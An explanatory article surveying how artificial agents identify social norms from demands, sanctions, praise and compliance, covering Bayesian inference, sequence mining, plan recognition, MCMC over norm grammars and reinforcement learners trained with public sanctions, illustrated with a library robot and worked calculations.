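# How artificial agents learn norms from demands, sanctions and praise, and what they leave out about other minds

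## What is a norm, and what can a newcomer observe of it?

Norms are a group's rules about what its members must, must not and may do in a given situation. Some are also laws, like the rule against theft. Others are not officially written down, such as how close to stand to someone or how loudly to talk to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), anyone who enters a community, by birth or later, has to learn which norms it has, whom each norm applies to and when, and what happens to people who break them. Humans learn much of this without anyone deliberately teaching them.

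A robot or a program that works among people faces the same task. Its designers can write in some norms beforehand, but Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget warn in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (2019) that this causes problems once the society around the agent changes. Alternatively, the agent can work out from evidence which norms hold. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) calls this task norm identification, while other researchers call it norm learning, norm recognition or norm detection. Much of the evidence is in how people react to each other: what they demand, punish and praise, and whose word they follow.

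### What people do and what they demand

A norm is a rule, held or enforced in a community, that requires, forbids or permits an action in a context. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) give two conditions for a community to have a norm. Enough of its members must follow an instruction to do (or not do) action A in context C, and enough of them must demand of each other that they follow it. The first condition is the descriptive side of a norm, what people usually do, and the second is the injunctive side, what they think ought to be done. Malle and colleagues class adding milk to coffee as a preference because, although many coffee drinkers do it, nobody insists that the others do the same. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other.

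A newcomer that only counts behaviour can therefore mistake habits for norms and miss norms that leave little trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, whose starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. An observer counting acts of sharing would have found few, even though the norm of sharing explained why the men hunted alone.

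Morris-Martin and colleagues instead adopt the definition "behaviour that is common in a society", which suits their study of how shared behaviour spreads through populations of programs. The milk would count as a norm under that definition. But a learner that needs to know what people will hold against it must find some way to learn injunctive norms.

Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm. They would still count something as a norm if a community could, in principle, maintain it without punishing anyone. A learner that learns norms only from punishments would miss a norm maintained this way.

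Norms also depend on context. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) point out in *Normativity* that hitting someone is fine in a boxing match but not in daily life. In preliminary research, Malle and colleagues asked people to state the norms for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they mentioned applied to only one scene. Agreement ranged from 94% for the most common norm to 21% for the eighth most common, so even people who know a place well may not be able to give a newcomer a settled list.

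### Required, forbidden and permitted

The three deontic categories are required, forbidden and permitted, named after deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains that one of the three is enough to define the others. An action is forbidden if not doing it is required, and permitted if it is not forbidden.

It follows that every required action is also permitted. Logicians therefore use a separate word, "optional", for an action that is neither required nor forbidden, which is what most people mean by "permitted". Every action is then either required, optional or forbidden, and never more than one of these, provided that nobody is ever obliged both to do a thing and not to do it. If nobody objects when a newcomer keeps quiet in a library, it can reasonably conclude that keeping quiet is permitted, but it can't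 yet tell whether keeping quiet is optional or required.

Demand also comes in degrees. English has "frowned upon" and "forbidden", "suggested" and "required", and Malle and colleagues found high agreement on how such phrases rank. They describe a single scale on which 0 means forbidden, 0.5 optional and 1 required. A score of 0.5 alone is ambiguous, because it fits both a community that leaves the action to each person and one that splits evenly between requiring and forbidding it. They cite a proposal to put a confidence interval around the estimate, which should help distinguish the two.

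### Demands, sanctions, praise and authority

Four kinds of evidence bear on the injunctive side of a norm. The evaluator is the person who demands, sanctions or praises, and the target is the person who receives the demand, sanction or praise. The newcomer may be the target or may watch what happens to others.

| Evidence | What it is | How the newcomer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A communication telling someone to do, stop or account for something, made as if they owed it | Someone tells the newcomer directly, or it overhears a demand on another person |
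| Sanction | A reaction that penalises an action, from a frown to exclusion | It experiences the sanction or observes one; others may also tell it about past cases |
| Praise | An expressed approval of an action or of the person who did it | It experiences the praise or observes someone else receiving it |
| Authority | A source whose say-so counts as evidence of a norm because of its position or standing | Someone tells it who is in charge, or it observes signs such as a uniform or other people's deference |

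Usage varies between fields. In *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, Hollander and Wu (2011) count rewards for conforming agents as sanctions too, whereas the table separates penalties from approval. They also discuss authority as an origin of norms, since authorities create some norms while others grow out of regular dealings between agents. An authority can also be a source of evidence about norms it did not create. A librarian, for example, may be the best person to ask about a library's rules despite having had no part in making them.

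These kinds of evidence are not equally common. Praise for mere compliance is rare. Malle and colleagues observe that nobody gets praised for standing in line, because the norm has made it normal, and that approval becomes more common mainly when someone does more than the norm requires. A learner that treated every compliment as evidence of a requirement would therefore infer requirements that nobody holds. Sanctions are better evidence, but they occur only when there is a violation. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* criticizes methods that wait for a signal of violation, because they have little to learn from where agents mostly comply. Malle and colleagues add that disapproval is infrequent in well-behaved societies, which are the ones where people would want an artificial agent to grow up.

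Morris-Martin and colleagues note that an unpunished action may still break a norm, because observers sometimes see a violation and decide that punishing it would be too great a burden on them.

Malle and colleagues include two kinds of evidence for newcomers besides reactions: patterns of behaviour and the consequences of an action, such as how it burdens the person who does it and whom it benefits. Patterns of behaviour reveal requirements better than they reveal prohibitions, because people who comply with a prohibition typically do nothing that an observer could see.

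### A phone call in the reading room

Suppose a library has just put a robot to work in its reading room, fetching and reshelving books. Nobody has given the robot a list of rules. On its first morning, a visitor's phone rings. He answers it at his table and talks for a while in an ordinary voice. A librarian with a staff badge walks over, tells him sharply to end the call, and stands there until he does.

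The robot saw:

- the visitor taking the call and talking at the table;
- the librarian's demand that he stop, her sharp tone (a mild sanction) and her badge (a sign of authority);
- the visitor ending the call;
- other readers sitting in silence, with nobody praising them for it.

It did not see:

- a written rule, or the librarian's own opinion of phone calls;
- whether she objected to the phone, to the talking or to how loud it was;
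- whether she was passing on a complaint, or had her manager watching from the desk;
- whether the visitor knew of any rule, or had an urgent reason to answer;
- what the other readers thought of the call, or of the telling-off;
- how the staff had treated earlier calls.

A single event can fit many rules. If a librarian scolds someone for talking on the phone, the library may forbid phone calls, all conversation, or anything louder than a whisper. The rule may cover only that room or the whole building. There may also be no rule, and the librarian may just be in a bad mood.

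### Norm identification as inference

The robot's problem has a standard mathematical form. It starts with a set of candidate norms, receives a stream of evidence, and shifts its confidence among the candidates as the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

P(N | D) = P(D | N) × P(N) / P(D)

N is one candidate norm, for instance "no phone calls in the reading room", and D is the evidence so far. P(N) is the prior, the probability the robot gave the candidate before seeing the evidence. P(D | N) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the candidate were the true norm. P(D) is the overall probability of the evidence, which the robot gets by multiplying prior and likelihood for each candidate and adding up the results. P(N | D) is the posterior, the robot's updated probability for the candidate. When the robot observes another event, this posterior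 becomes the new prior.

Evidence helps distinguish two candidate norms only if it is more probable under one than the other. A rule against phone calls and a rule against all talking both make the telling-off likely, so the telling-off does little to distinguish them. If the librarian watched two readers chat at a normal volume and did nothing, that would help much more. The list of candidates should include "no norm covers this", or the robot will attribute every frown to a norm. The robot also can't infer a norm that is missing from the list.

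A learner's prior beliefs can outweigh what it observes. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), a Bayesian model closely predicted how ordinary people infer obligations and prohibitions from behaviour. But many participants were already certain that the norm existed before they observed any behaviour, which made it hard to detect whether seeing people comply raised their confidence. A new robot has no such beliefs unless its designers supply them.

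Several norms can hold at once, so each candidate is, strictly, a combination of rules, and twenty possible rules give more than a million combinations. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) updates the probability of each rule separately, an approximation that keeps the computation manageable.

### Three things behind a reaction

The likelihood is the harder part of the formula. It is the probability that this librarian snaps at this visitor if the library forbids phone calls, and it depends on at least three things the robot cannot see.

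The evaluator's normative belief is what she herself thinks is required, forbidden or permitted, whether or not she shows it. It is distinct from the library's norm, since her colleagues may not share her view. People can also misjudge what those around them think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms cites interviews in which all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A newcomer who asked these landlords about local standards would have been misled, even though they answered honestly.

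The evaluator's motives and information also shape what she does. The librarian might enforce a rule she finds silly because her manager is watching, or say nothing about a call she disapproves of because she hates confrontation. According to the same entry, a 1969 study found that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them, rather than on what they personally thought right. The librarian also reacts to what she believes happened, so if she mistakes a call to an ambulance for a chat with a friend, she is sincerely angry about something the caller did not do.

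How people respond to a violation can also depend on what the target intended and knew. Schmidt and Rakoczy treat it as obvious that how people interpret the intention behind an action affects how they judge it morally. They add that judging an act to be wrong can also change what people think was intended. A gentle word to a visitor who plainly did not know the rule may therefore reflect his ignorance, and the robot would be mistaken to read it as a sign of a weak norm.

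To work out the likelihood in full, the robot would have to consider the possible combinations of beliefs, motives and intentions and weigh each by its probability. This requires theory of mind, the ability to infer another's beliefs, desires and intentions from what they do and say. Because this is a lot of work, *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* uses one of several possible shortcuts. Each agent assumes that all the others act as if they knew the norms for certain, so it never has to infer what they believe. The assumption is probably harmless where everyone knows the rules, but less so where someone, such as a new librarian, may not.

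In 2024 the computer scientists Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus objected that existing systems for learning norms mostly learn outward responses, such as praise, rather than the normative beliefs of the people who respond, and that many ignore the learner's unavoidable uncertainty about other people's minds. How much these omissions matter depends on what the learner has to do. A robot that only has to avoid being scolded needs to learn less than one that has to predict what a librarian will do after her manager has gone home.

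## How do agents infer rules from seeing others sanctioned?

The simplest systems for norm identification don't model the mind of the person giving a reprimand. They record what people did before each reprimand and look for what those records have in common. *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) describes such a system for software agents that move between simulated communities, with littering in a park as the running example.

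### Mining the moments before a sanction

Agents in the simulated park can move around, eat and litter. A few of them disapprove of littering and yell or shake their heads at agents that do it. A newcomer knows none of this in advance, and works towards the rule in five steps:

1. It records the events it can see, along with the agents involved, and keeps the most recent ones (the last 20, for example).
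2. It picks out the signals of disapproval. Yelling and head-shaking both go into its memory as "sanction".
3. For each sanction, it looks back over a fixed window of events, say three, that involve the sanctioned agent and its sanctioner. These events form an episode.
4. It removes actions that are too common to explain much. Agents in a park spend most of their time moving around, so moving drops out.
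5. It counts how often each remaining action, or sequence of actions, appears in the episodes. Anything that reaches a set threshold becomes a candidate norm.

The last step is a form of association rule mining, which shops use to find out which products people buy together. The order of actions matters, and so does repetition, because people in a park might tolerate one piece of litter but not two.

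Savarimuthu and colleagues work through an example with ten episodes. Eating and littering each appear in all ten, as does eating followed by littering. Littering followed by eating appears in five, and eating twice in a row appears in one. If the threshold is 50%, the newcomer has four candidate norms, which are bans on eating, on littering, on eating and then littering, and on littering and then eating.

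The newcomer can't tell from the counts alone which of these candidates is the real norm, so it asks a nearby agent about them one at a time. If the agent confirms a candidate, the newcomer adds it to its list of identified norms; otherwise, it moves on to the next.

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, a later account of the same architecture, gives two reasons for a newcomer to observe other agents first instead of asking for the rules on arrival. A complete list of a community's norms may be long and mostly irrelevant to what the newcomer wants to do. Other agents may also lie, and a newcomer that already has some candidate norms is harder to mislead, although a liar can still give a false answer about a candidate.

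The simulated park had 100 agents: 50 that never littered, 46 that littered but could learn, and four that punished litterers. One agent found seven candidate norms with the threshold at 25%, three at 50%, and only one, a ban on eating, at 100%. Littering was the only thing the punishers objected to, but it appeared in just half of the agent's episodes, so at 100% the agent had only the wrong rule to ask its neighbours about.

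The algorithm measures how often an action comes before a sanction, but not how often the same action goes unsanctioned. Agents presumably eat before they have any rubbish to drop, so eating appears in the episodes no matter how many agents eat without being sanctioned. In *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues describe an earlier version of the system that gave a single action credit only if it came immediately before the sanction. On the same ten episodes, littering scored 50% and eating 30%. That version does better here, but it would miss the cause whenever an offender did something else before anyone reacted.

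With this architecture, an agent that moved through four societies with different norms learned the norm of each one. When agents returned to a society they had left, on average about 80% of those with a memory of past norms had identified the norm, compared with 50% of those without. The memory helps only if the norms stay the same while the agent is away.

### When the offence is something left undone

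A record of what someone did includes any action that broke a prohibition, but not the action they failed to take when they broke an obligation. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest that the same architecture can handle obligations by looking for a missing event, such as a payment that never arrived.

A learner needs to see cases where an action was performed to notice when it is missing. Suppose waiters in a simulated restaurant yell at some of the customers who don't tip. The learner first separates the episodes that contain a sanction from those that don't. It then finds what the sanctioned episodes share, such as the customer paying and leaving. Next, it searches the other episodes for customers who also paid and left but did something else in between. If all of them tipped, tipping after paying becomes a candidate obligation, and the learner asks another agent to confirm it.

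Researchers tested this comparison of sanctioned and unsanctioned episodes in a restaurant with 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not and four waiters, and the agents identified the tipping norm. A library robot would need to make the same kind of comparison to work out why a librarian calls back a reader who has left a pile of books on the table. It might also have helped in the park example, where many agents ate without anyone yelling at them.

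### Watching people who comply

In a library where people rarely break the rules, a robot that relies on sanctions to learn norms may learn slowly. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, by Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi, instead presents a way to learn norms from agents that follow them.

The observer watches an agent act and uses a plan recogniser, a program that works out which goal the agent is pursuing and by what plan. It then uses a planner to list the other plans that would have reached the same goal from the same starting point. Comparing the two gives it evidence about both kinds of norm:

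- **Obligations.** The observer begins by suspecting every possible obligation. Each time an agent completes a task without taking some step, the observer stops suspecting that the step is obligatory for that task. The steps that survive are those that every agent takes.
- **Prohibitions.** If an alternative plan contains a step that the agent did not take, the observer suspects that the step is prohibited. If it ever sees an agent take the step, it clears the step for good.

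Suppose readers in the library always go out to the corridor to answer their phones. The robot knows they could answer at their tables, so it can suspect that calls are banned in the reading room, even if it has never seen anyone told off.

A single violation can make this method reject a real norm. If a visitor answers his phone at the table once, the robot concludes that no ban exists and never reconsiders. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a second version that counts the evidence for and against each norm and accepts the norm if the ratio of the two exceeds a threshold.

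Even if everybody complies, the method can infer norms that don't exist. If the only way to the corridor leads past the returns desk, walking past the desk will look like an obligation for anyone taking a call. Readers might also avoid calls in the reading room because the signal there is poor, which could look like a prohibition. The method assumes the observer knows about such natural advantages and drawbacks, and its plan comparison does not yet account for how burdensome different actions are. Later Bayesian models are designed to separate what people want from what norms require.

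The evidence that the method works is thin. Oren and Meneguzzi describe an unpublished trial of a simpler version on a simulated road network where all the drivers complied with the norms. This version identified the places that drivers had to visit or avoid, but it also produced many false obligations when it had data from only a few journeys. Oren and Meneguzzi give no accuracy figures.

### Updating on scoldings and silences

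Most communities have some violations and a good deal of compliance, so a learner should be able to use both. Bayes' rule allows this. Suppose the library robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the library forbids phone calls in the reading room. It assumes that a librarian scolds a caller with probability 0.6 if the library forbids calls and 0.05 if it does not. After it sees one caller get a scolding, its probability becomes:

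(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

If the first caller had instead finished his call without a scolding, the probability would have dropped:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.84 ≈ 0.10

The same calculation is simpler in odds, which are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another. The robot starts with odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, that there is a ban. A scolding multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.05, or 12. An unscolded call multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.42. It takes three unscolded calls to cancel out one scolding, and the sequence-mining algorithm for prohibitions would have ignored all three.

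*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) uses odds of this kind to combine sanctions with knowledge of agents' plans. It compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms. This avoids calculating the overall probability of the evidence, P(D), which is difficult when several norms may hold at once or overlap.

Their agents travel through a graph, a network of points with links between them. Each point stands for a situation, and each link for an action that leads from one situation to the next. The norm language has six types of norm, three obligations and three matching prohibitions:

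| When the norm applies | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| On any journey | Visit point n at some stage | Never visit n |
| On reaching point c | Go to n next | Do not go to n next |
| After leaving point c | Visit n at some later stage | Do not visit n afterwards |

The observer sees an agent's path and any sanctions along the way, and updates the odds of every candidate norm twice, once based on the sanctions and once based on the choice of path.

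The update for sanctions depends on three probabilities: that somebody notices a violation, that they sanction it once they have noticed, and that somebody punishes the agent for a reason unrelated to any norm. The experiments set these at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. If a step violates a norm, the probability of seeing a sanction is:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.98

If a step violates no norm, the probability of a sanction is 0.01. A sanction at a step that a candidate norm forbids multiplies that candidate's odds by about 98, while the absence of a sanction there divides them by about 50. A sanction at any other step leaves the candidate's odds unchanged, because it is equally likely under the candidate and under the hypothesis that there are no norms.

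For the choice of path, the observer calculates how likely an agent was to take it:

P(path | norm) = c × (share of compliant plans that contain the path) + (1 − c) × (share of all plans that contain the path)

Here c is the proportion of agents that choose to comply. Suppose an agent can reach its destination through point A or point B, the candidate norm forbids B, and c is 0.99. Without the norm, the agent takes each route with probability 0.5. With the norm, it takes A with probability 0.995 and B with probability 0.005. Seeing it take A roughly doubles the odds that the norm exists, while seeing it take B divides them by 100.

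Now suppose that the agent takes B and somebody sanctions it. The sanction multiplies the odds by 98, but the choice of B divides them by 100, so they hardly change. If 99% of agents are assumed to comply, seeing someone break a rule is strong evidence that the rule does not exist. If only 70% are assumed to comply, the choice of B multiplies the odds by just 0.3, and the two pieces of evidence together multiply them by about 29. Cranefield and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that sanctions made more difference when violations were more common.

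The method assumes that the observer knows which plans are available to the agents and can infer where each agent started and where it is heading. This is reasonable for passengers on a bus network with a public timetable. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that an observer without this information may have to assume other agents are like itself. The method also tests norms one at a time, and the experiments assume that agents have no preference among the plans that reach a goal.

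### How accurate is the combined method?

Different norms can have the same effect on behaviour. If there are only two routes, forbidding one amounts to requiring the other. Cranefield and colleagues therefore tested whether a learner would comply with the true norms, rather than whether it had identified them exactly. They measured precision, the percentage of the learner's own plans that comply with the true norms, and recall, the percentage of all compliant plans that the learner would use. A learner with low recall avoids many things that are allowed.

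They ran all three methods on a graph with 35 points and seven true norms, and repeated each test 50 times. After 20 observations, the average results were:

| Chance that an agent disregards the norms | Bayesian method: precision / recall | Sequence mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
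| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The Bayesian method performed much better than plan recognition and sequence mining. Cranefield and colleagues explain that the other two methods infer too many norms, which rule out nearly everything the agent could do. This fits the results for plan recognition, which inferred between 25 and 28 norms after 20 observations, compared with 18 for the Bayesian method. It fits sequence mining less well, because that method inferred only about eight norms when violations were rare and still had a recall of 5%.

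The comparison also favoured the Bayesian method, since the true norms came from its own norm language. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge this possible mismatch, but consider the test valid because it measures behaviour. Even with this advantage, about a third of the learner's plans broke at least one norm (a precision of 65%).

### Learning norms that nobody listed in advance

The 2016 method works only with norms on a predefined list, which had 1,932 entries in the travel experiments. If the norm language allowed conditions inside conditions, the list would be infinite.

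Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replace the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of smaller parts. Each grammar rule has a probability, and these probabilities determine the prior probability of every possible norm. The hypothesis that there is no norm has a prior of 0.5, and simple norms have higher priors than complicated ones.

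The learner then searches this infinite set with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling, a type of random walk. It starts from a randomly generated norm, and at each step it replaces a random part of the current norm and scores the result by how well it fits the prior and the observations. It always accepts the change if the score is high enough, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that depends on the score. Over a long enough walk, the proportion of time spent on each norm approaches that norm's posterior probability. Cranefield and Dhiman also give less weight to norms that explain the observations no better than having no norm, so that the search spends less time on irrelevant rules.

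They tested this on a simulated robot arm that moves coloured blocks between three zones. After the robot placed a red block in zone 1, the true norm required it to put the next block in zone 2, except that it could put square blocks in zone 3. The 2016 language could not express such exceptions. Nobody sanctioned the robot, so the observer had to learn from its moves alone.

When the robot disregarded the norm in at most 25% of its runs, the search identified the true norm, or one with the same effect, as the most probable explanation. With more violations, it sometimes rated "no norm" as more probable. When the observer adopted the norm that the search had visited most often, precision stayed between 77% and 98%, and recall between 88% and 98%, even when the robot disregarded the norm in up to 55% of runs. These figures come from tests of a single true norm, with three trials at each level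 of violation.

Unlike its predecessor, the method can learn norms that the designers did not think of, provided that they can be built from the grammar. It is not consistently more accurate, however. On the older travel task, when 1% of behaviour disregarded the norms, it had slightly better precision (68% against 65%) but worse recall (90% against 96%). At 30%, it was somewhat worse on both.

The search was good at finding a likely norm, but its samples were not a reliable guide to how confident the learner should be in it. Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten walks at a time and checked whether they settled on the same answer. The statistic for this should fall towards 1 as the walks get longer, but on average it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. A robot deciding whether to act on a rule or ask a librarian first would need to know how confident to be in the rule.

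### What these systems assume about sanctions

A learner that uses sanctions must first recognise them. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult and treat the solution as a black box. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* suggests that software for detecting emotions from faces and messages could recognise sanctions. Cranefield and colleagues point out that people can tell from shouting or angry gestures that someone is displeased, even if they can't hear what it is about. But many sanctions are quieter. When someone takes a call in a library, the librarian may just walk over and stand by the table for a moment. A robot that misses this sanction would conclude that nobody minded the call.

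Sanctions must also come promptly. The Bayesian method assumes that they follow the violation immediately, and sequence mining covers only the events within a limited window before the sanction. Savarimuthu and colleagues give the example of a speeding fine that arrives a couple of days later, when an observer would have trouble connecting it to the driving.

The agents also assume that a sanction means somebody broke a community norm. In the park simulation, the punishers act on their personal norms. Four agents out of 100 dislike littering and yell at those who do it, and the others record a norm of the whole group. Four objectors would hardly be enough for a norm by Malle and colleagues' definition. Asking other agents does not fix this, because any agent that has already picked up the norm can confirm it, including one that got it from a punisher.

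The learners also drop a norm when they stop seeing sanctions for breaking it. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* notes that sanctions may have stopped because everyone now accepts the norm. An agent that drops it may be punished and have to relearn it.

Cranefield and colleagues allow for sanctions that have nothing to do with a norm, such as those motivated by malice or the sanctioner's personal values. But they assign these sanctions a single small probability for the whole population, even though evaluators differ in their motives. They propose accounting for the trustworthiness of the agents involved in future work.

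In the reading room example, 0.05 is the probability that a librarian scolds a caller when no rule forbids calls. Suppose that this librarian is short-tempered and the probability is really 0.3. One scolding should then raise the robot's probability of a ban from 0.2 to 0.33. A robot that uses 0.05 for every librarian would raise it to 0.75.

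## What do reinforcement learners acquire from public sanctions?

The systems in the previous section produce rules that a person could read, such as a ban on littering. Reinforcement learning instead produces a policy, which is a way of choosing actions based on what the agent observes. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. If other agents penalise it for littering, it will tend to litter less, whether or not it represents any rule.

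When several such agents share a world, researchers describe the situation as a Markov game. At each step the world is in some state, and each agent sees only part of it. Every agent picks an action, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on all the actions together and partly on chance. Each agent tries to maximise its own total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

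### Learning what the group punishes

Agents that pursue only their own reward often fail to cooperate, even when all of them would gain from it. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) add public sanctions to the Markov game to see whether norms could help.

The basic unit is the sanctioning opportunity, a situation in which one agent can reward or punish another. For each state s, the set J(s) contains the ordered pair (i, j) if agent i can sanction agent j in that state. In the simulations, agents punish each other by firing a beam, so (i, j) is in J(s) when j is within range of i's beam. If i fires, this counts as disapproval (z = 1), and if i doesn't, it counts as approval (z = 0).

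After each step, every agent receives a record of all the opportunities from that step. Each entry has the form (i, j, c, z), where c is the context agent i saw before it decided. Rewards stay private, much as human drivers can hear each other honk without having access to each other's rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip, or to a database that every self-driving car on the road could read.

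The record includes the times when nobody fired, so it avoids a weakness of the sequence-mining algorithm, which ignored unpunished behaviour. But it also counts every silence as approval, even when a librarian stays silent only to avoid an argument.

Vinitsky and colleagues call their agent the Classifier Norm Model. It has its own classifier, a neural network that takes a context c and outputs Ψ(c), the predicted probability of disapproval. The classifier learns by reducing its average error over the public record, where the error for one entry is:

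−[z × log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) × log(1 − Ψ(c))]

The classifier's error is largest when it is confident and wrong. If it gives disapproval a probability of 0.9, its error is about 0.1 when the agent fires and 2.3 when it does not.

The agent also gets an extra reward, on top of what it earns in the game, that depends on whether its own punishments agree with the classifier:

- +α if it fires and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5;
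- −β if it fires and Ψ(c) is below 0.5;
- 0 if it does not fire.

In most of the experiments, β is twice α. This reward represents a motive that Vinitsky and colleagues attribute to people, the urge to disapprove of whatever their group disapproves of.

The classifier can predict disapproval even when most agents don't punish a behaviour. Training uses separate samples of punished and unpunished opportunities and weights them equally. Suppose agents fire on 2% of all opportunities, but on 4% of those where the target is grey. An ideal classifier trained this way would output about 0.67 for a grey target, so every agent would start to earn a bonus for firing at grey agents. This helps explain what Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect, in which a slight early pattern of punishment grows into a norm.

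### A norm that nobody wanted

The agents were tested in two games. In the first, 16 agents live among red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in any colour. Each colour grows faster when it makes up a larger share of the berries, so the group does best by settling on one. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others.

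In the second game, agents eat apples, which grow only if the group cleans up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and can turn grey when it eats, so others can see who has been contributing. The first hit from a beam freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the agent is marked removes it for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

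The comparison agents used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and had the same beams, but got no reward for punishing in line with the group. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the most common colour came to make up more than half of all berries on average in groups with the Classifier Norm Model. These groups also earned more total reward than the comparison groups, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment, and they earned more over 10 runs of the pollution game as well. Their agents hit each other about as often as the comparison agents did in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the gain must have come from a change in how they used their beams. In the berry game, agents that planted the dominant colour became less likely to be hit than those that planted a rival colour or nothing.

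Some of the groups settled on blue, even though every member would do better with red or green. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't plant at all, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue, and the group keeps planting it. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many such norms, but it is undesirable in a robot.

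The record also includes hits that agents fire to compete for food, not to express disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that an early "norm" may be as simple as firing at anyone who might take a berry you can see. The classifier cannot distinguish these hits from rebukes, so it can treat one agent's attempt to keep a berry for itself as evidence that the group disapproves of taking it.

Three further tests, all in the pollution game, changed parts of the design:

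- **Continued learning.** In the main experiments the classifier stops learning after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, the group's total reward rose sharply and then fell away. The classifier may forget how to judge a behaviour that punishment has eliminated, which lets the behaviour return. It may also learn from stray hits on agents that were cooperating.
- **Private sanctions.** When each agent learned only from the sanctions it observed itself, groups still did better than the comparison agents, but not as well as with a public record.
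- **Equal bonus and penalty.** Setting both α and β to 0.9 lowered the total reward slightly.

The classifier sees a single image from just before the decision to punish, so it can learn only norms whose violations leave a visible trace. In these games the trace is a change of colour, but taking a phone call in a library leaves no such mark. Training also takes hundreds of millions of steps per run, far more experience than Bayesian learners of explicit rules need.

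### Why a pointless rule helped

The Classifier Norm Model simultaneously learns what counts as a violation and how to punish it. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) fixed the norms in advance to study enforcement and compliance in isolation.

The agents earn four points for each berry they eat. One kind of berry is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of every later berry to one point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it has difficulty learning which one was responsible. Agents can also fire a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target.

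The experiment had three conditions:

- **No rules.** No berry is taboo.
- **Important rule.** The poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see this itself. Anyone who hits a marked agent makes a net gain of 15 points instead of losing 20.
- **Silly rule.** The poisonous berry is taboo, and so is one harmless berry, with the same marking and the same rewards for punishers.

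Each population had 12 agents, and eight of them played in each 1,000-step episode. Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of rules they did, because the punishment came soon after they ate the berry and was much easier to connect to it. The group also scored more points in total than it did without rules, even though every successful punishment took more points from the target than it gave the punisher.

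For part of the training, populations with the silly rule earned more than those with only the important rule, even though the silly rule led agents to punish each other for eating good food, which should only have lowered their earnings. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations in each condition. The advantage was clear in the fourth and fifth periods, even after correcting for the ten comparisons.

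They explain this by the order in which agents learn. Agents first stop firing at unmarked agents, then get better at catching marked ones, and finally start to avoid the taboo berries, because they have little reason to until punishment is reliable. Agents can use the same skill to chase and hit any offender, but to comply with a rule they must learn to recognise the particular berry it forbids. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, so agents get more practice at punishing. Once they are good at it, breaking the important rule brings quick and near-certain punishment.

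Two further results support the explanation. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and could have been due to chance. Köster and colleagues also tested agents at various points in training by putting each one alone in a room with a single object. Agents that had trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more and were quicker to fire at a marked agent.

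People may transfer enforcement skills in a similar way. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish certain violations learn general rules about punishing and apply them to new violations.

Köster and colleagues say they have not shown how punishment or taboos arise, because they built in both the marks on offenders and the rewards for punishing them. This also limits what their agents can be said to know about norms. An agent can enforce a taboo without working out which berry is taboo, because it can identify offenders by their colour. It also doesn't learn that only one of the two taboos protects the group.

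### Hints and warnings

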